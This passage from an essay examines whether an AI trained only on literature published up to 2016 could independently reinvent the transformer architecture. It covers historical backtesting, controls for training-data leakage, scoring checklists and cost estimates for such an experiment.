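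If the success survived all this, it would show that the published knowledge was sufficient for that solver, but not that the step was obvious to a person of ordinary skill. The stronger the solver, the weaker the evidence that the step was obvious. In November 2026 an AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859, but that doesn't show they had been close to a proof all along.

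A solver's failure proves even less, unless it has made other discoveries of similar difficulty. It could fail because the theory was out of reach, but also because the model was weak, the books were badly scanned or German journals were missing.

There may be a deeper reason for failure. Zahavy (2026), of Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models cannot make this kind of discovery at all. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, as in a mathematical proof. Induction finds a rule in many examples. Abduction, the "jump" of the title, invents an explanation for something surprising. He grants that language models are good at induction and are getting good at deduction.

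Zahavy's main evidence is general relativity, because Einstein had so little data. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's weight and its resistance to being pushed are proportional, which Newton's theory assumed. The only known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers blamed it on an undiscovered planet. Einstein could infer almost nothing from this by induction, and deduction cannot supply its own premises. According to Zahavy, Einstein got his premises by imagining physical experiences, and a system trained on text has no such experiences to draw on. Zahavy proposes world models, which simulate physical situations consistently, as the remedy, and The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* takes its title from this proposal.

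The argument explains why general relativity was hard, but it is less convincing on why text could never be enough, because people have written a great deal about falling and about lifts. Results from later in 2026 also weaken an absolute "cannot", though not decisively. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity, both from ten days in November, and notes that people still supplied the initial strategies. Zahavy could classify the proof as deduction, while the gravity framework looks more like a jump but is so far only a candidate.

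Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, takes a position in between. In May an AI had disproved mathematician Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture. 张 quotes Mullainathan calling this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions, though he adds that it was still combining ideas from the mathematical literature. In July he and his colleagues had given a different kind of model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system.

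Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, make a more cautious claim than Zahavy's. They think the missing skill is asking the right questions and choosing the principles a theory should obey. They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks, and they give examples by AI of the first two but put a question mark under the third.

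How much this matters depends on the discovery. Most of the transformer's parts had already been published, and its inventors could test a guess in days. Testing whether the transformer was derivable requires a much smaller leap than the same test for general relativity.

### Letting later papers do the grading

Another method does not require choosing a famous discovery in advance. In Mao (2026), *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, a system reads papers published up to a cutoff date and writes research questions, which cannot be changed afterward. Later papers then show whether scientists answered each question, made progress on it, asked it themselves or ignored it.

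Mao tried this on astronomy, with a cutoff at the end of 2020. Later papers took up 96% of the questions that a language model wrote. This is weak evidence of foresight, because astronomers study so many questions that later papers also took up 73% of those made by filling in templates at random. On the stricter measure of questions that later work answered, the language model scored 15%, the random templates scored 11%, and a method that began by looking for patterns in the evidence of the old papers scored 39%.

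The language model's training data included many of the later papers, so Mao repeated the test with four cutoffs. For the last cutoff, the papers used for grading came out after the model's training. The share of answered questions stayed about the same. Any test that withholds an answer could use this check, because a solver that succeeds only on discoveries made before its training ended is probably reproducing them from its training data.

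The grading was unreliable. Two people who labelled the same 90 items had an agreement score of 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Leading AI models agreed with one another more, scoring 0.60, but scored only 0.17 to 0.26 with one of the two people. Mao has also fixed 200 questions, dated August 17, 2026, for grading against the papers of 2027 to 2030, which can't leak answers because they don't exist yet.

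### A test for the transformer

The same method could show whether the transformer followed from work published by the end of 2016. It suits AI better than physics because the AI literature is digital and nearly all in English, and copies of the web saved in 2016 cannot contain anything from 2017. The experiments also cost little to run today, so the solver can get real results instead of a committee's recollections.

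The solver would be a new language model trained only on such copies, together with papers and code from the same period. Authors revise their papers, so a 2016 paper downloaded today may be a 2018 version that cites the transformer. The library must therefore use the version that was online at the time. Luo and colleagues mention families of models with a cutoff for every year from 2000 to 2024, but the largest has only 4 billion parameters. A training run of 10²⁴ operations, about three times GPT-3's, would suit a model with 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens, and would cost about $1 million at the H100 price used earlier.

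For post-training, the developers could use old mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check, so that no modern model is involved. The solver's tools also have to date from 2016, because current neural network software includes the transformer as a ready-made component, and a solver that could list the package's contents would find it.

The first prompt should be a direct quote from the period, such as a passage on remaining problems from the end of a 2016 translation paper. A second could ask for a translator that doesn't read word by word, which other researchers were already trying to build. A third could suggest using attention alone. If the solver succeeds only with the third prompt, it has shown only that it can build a transformer when given that suggestion.

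In each attempt, the solver would get 4 × 10²⁰ operations of computing, ten times what the transformer paper's experiments used, to test its ideas on the standard translation data. At the end it would submit one design and predict how well that design would perform when scaled up. It could submit only one because a solver that lists a thousand combinations of known parts will include the transformer without having any reason to prefer it. The experiments for a hundred attempts would cost about $42,000.

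Scoring needs a checklist, fixed beforehand, of what counts as a transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) describes a network based solely on attention, without recurrence or convolution. The design also needs some way of marking word order, since attention by itself ignores it. Several people should apply the checklist without knowing which solver or cutoff a design came from, and publish how often they agreed.

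The other part is performance. According to the lecture slides *Attention & Transformers*, the best neural translator in 2014 needed five LSTM networks combined to score 34.8 on English to French. The 2017 abstract gives 41.1 for a single transformer. A different design that did as well would also be important, because it would mean the literature of 2016 contained more than one way forward.

Some of the software for such an experiment already exists. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025) describes a system that proposes new network designs with the help of a library of 297 papers, checks that each design runs, trains it and scores it on 29 benchmarks. But the system does not withhold the answer, because it can search the web and the models behind it were trained on text about the transformer.

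The most informative control would be to repeat the test with earlier cutoffs.

| Cutoff (end of year) | Important work the solver could newly read | What frequent success would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | LSTMs and early neural translation | Leakage |
| 2014 | Attention added to a recurrent network | Leakage, or a much shorter path than people think |
| 2015 | Several layers of attention; residual connections | The transformer was within reach about a year and a half early |
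| 2016 | Self-attention; layer normalisation; translation without recurrence | The transformer followed from published work |

Success should become more common down the table. If the top and bottom rows have the same success rate, information about the withheld answer has leaked into the experiment.

Ideas that failed or never caught on provide another control. Capsule networks, for example, have had little influence since 2017. If a solver proposes something like them for image recognition as often as it proposes transformers for translation, and predicts that both will do equally well, it can produce plausible ideas of the period but can't tell which will work. The test should also include an easy target. In late 2014, several groups independently built programs that describe photographs by joining an image-recognition network to a recurrent one. A solver with a cutoff a few months earlier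 should find that combination. If it can't, it is too weak for its failure to find the transformer to count as evidence that the transformer wasn't derivable.

Nobody appears to have published such an experiment for the transformer or any other major AI design. If all of the 100 attempts failed, the true success rate would probably be below 3%. The transformer could still have been within reach in 2016, because at a success rate of 1%, a hundred independent teams would have had a 63% chance of at least one finding it.
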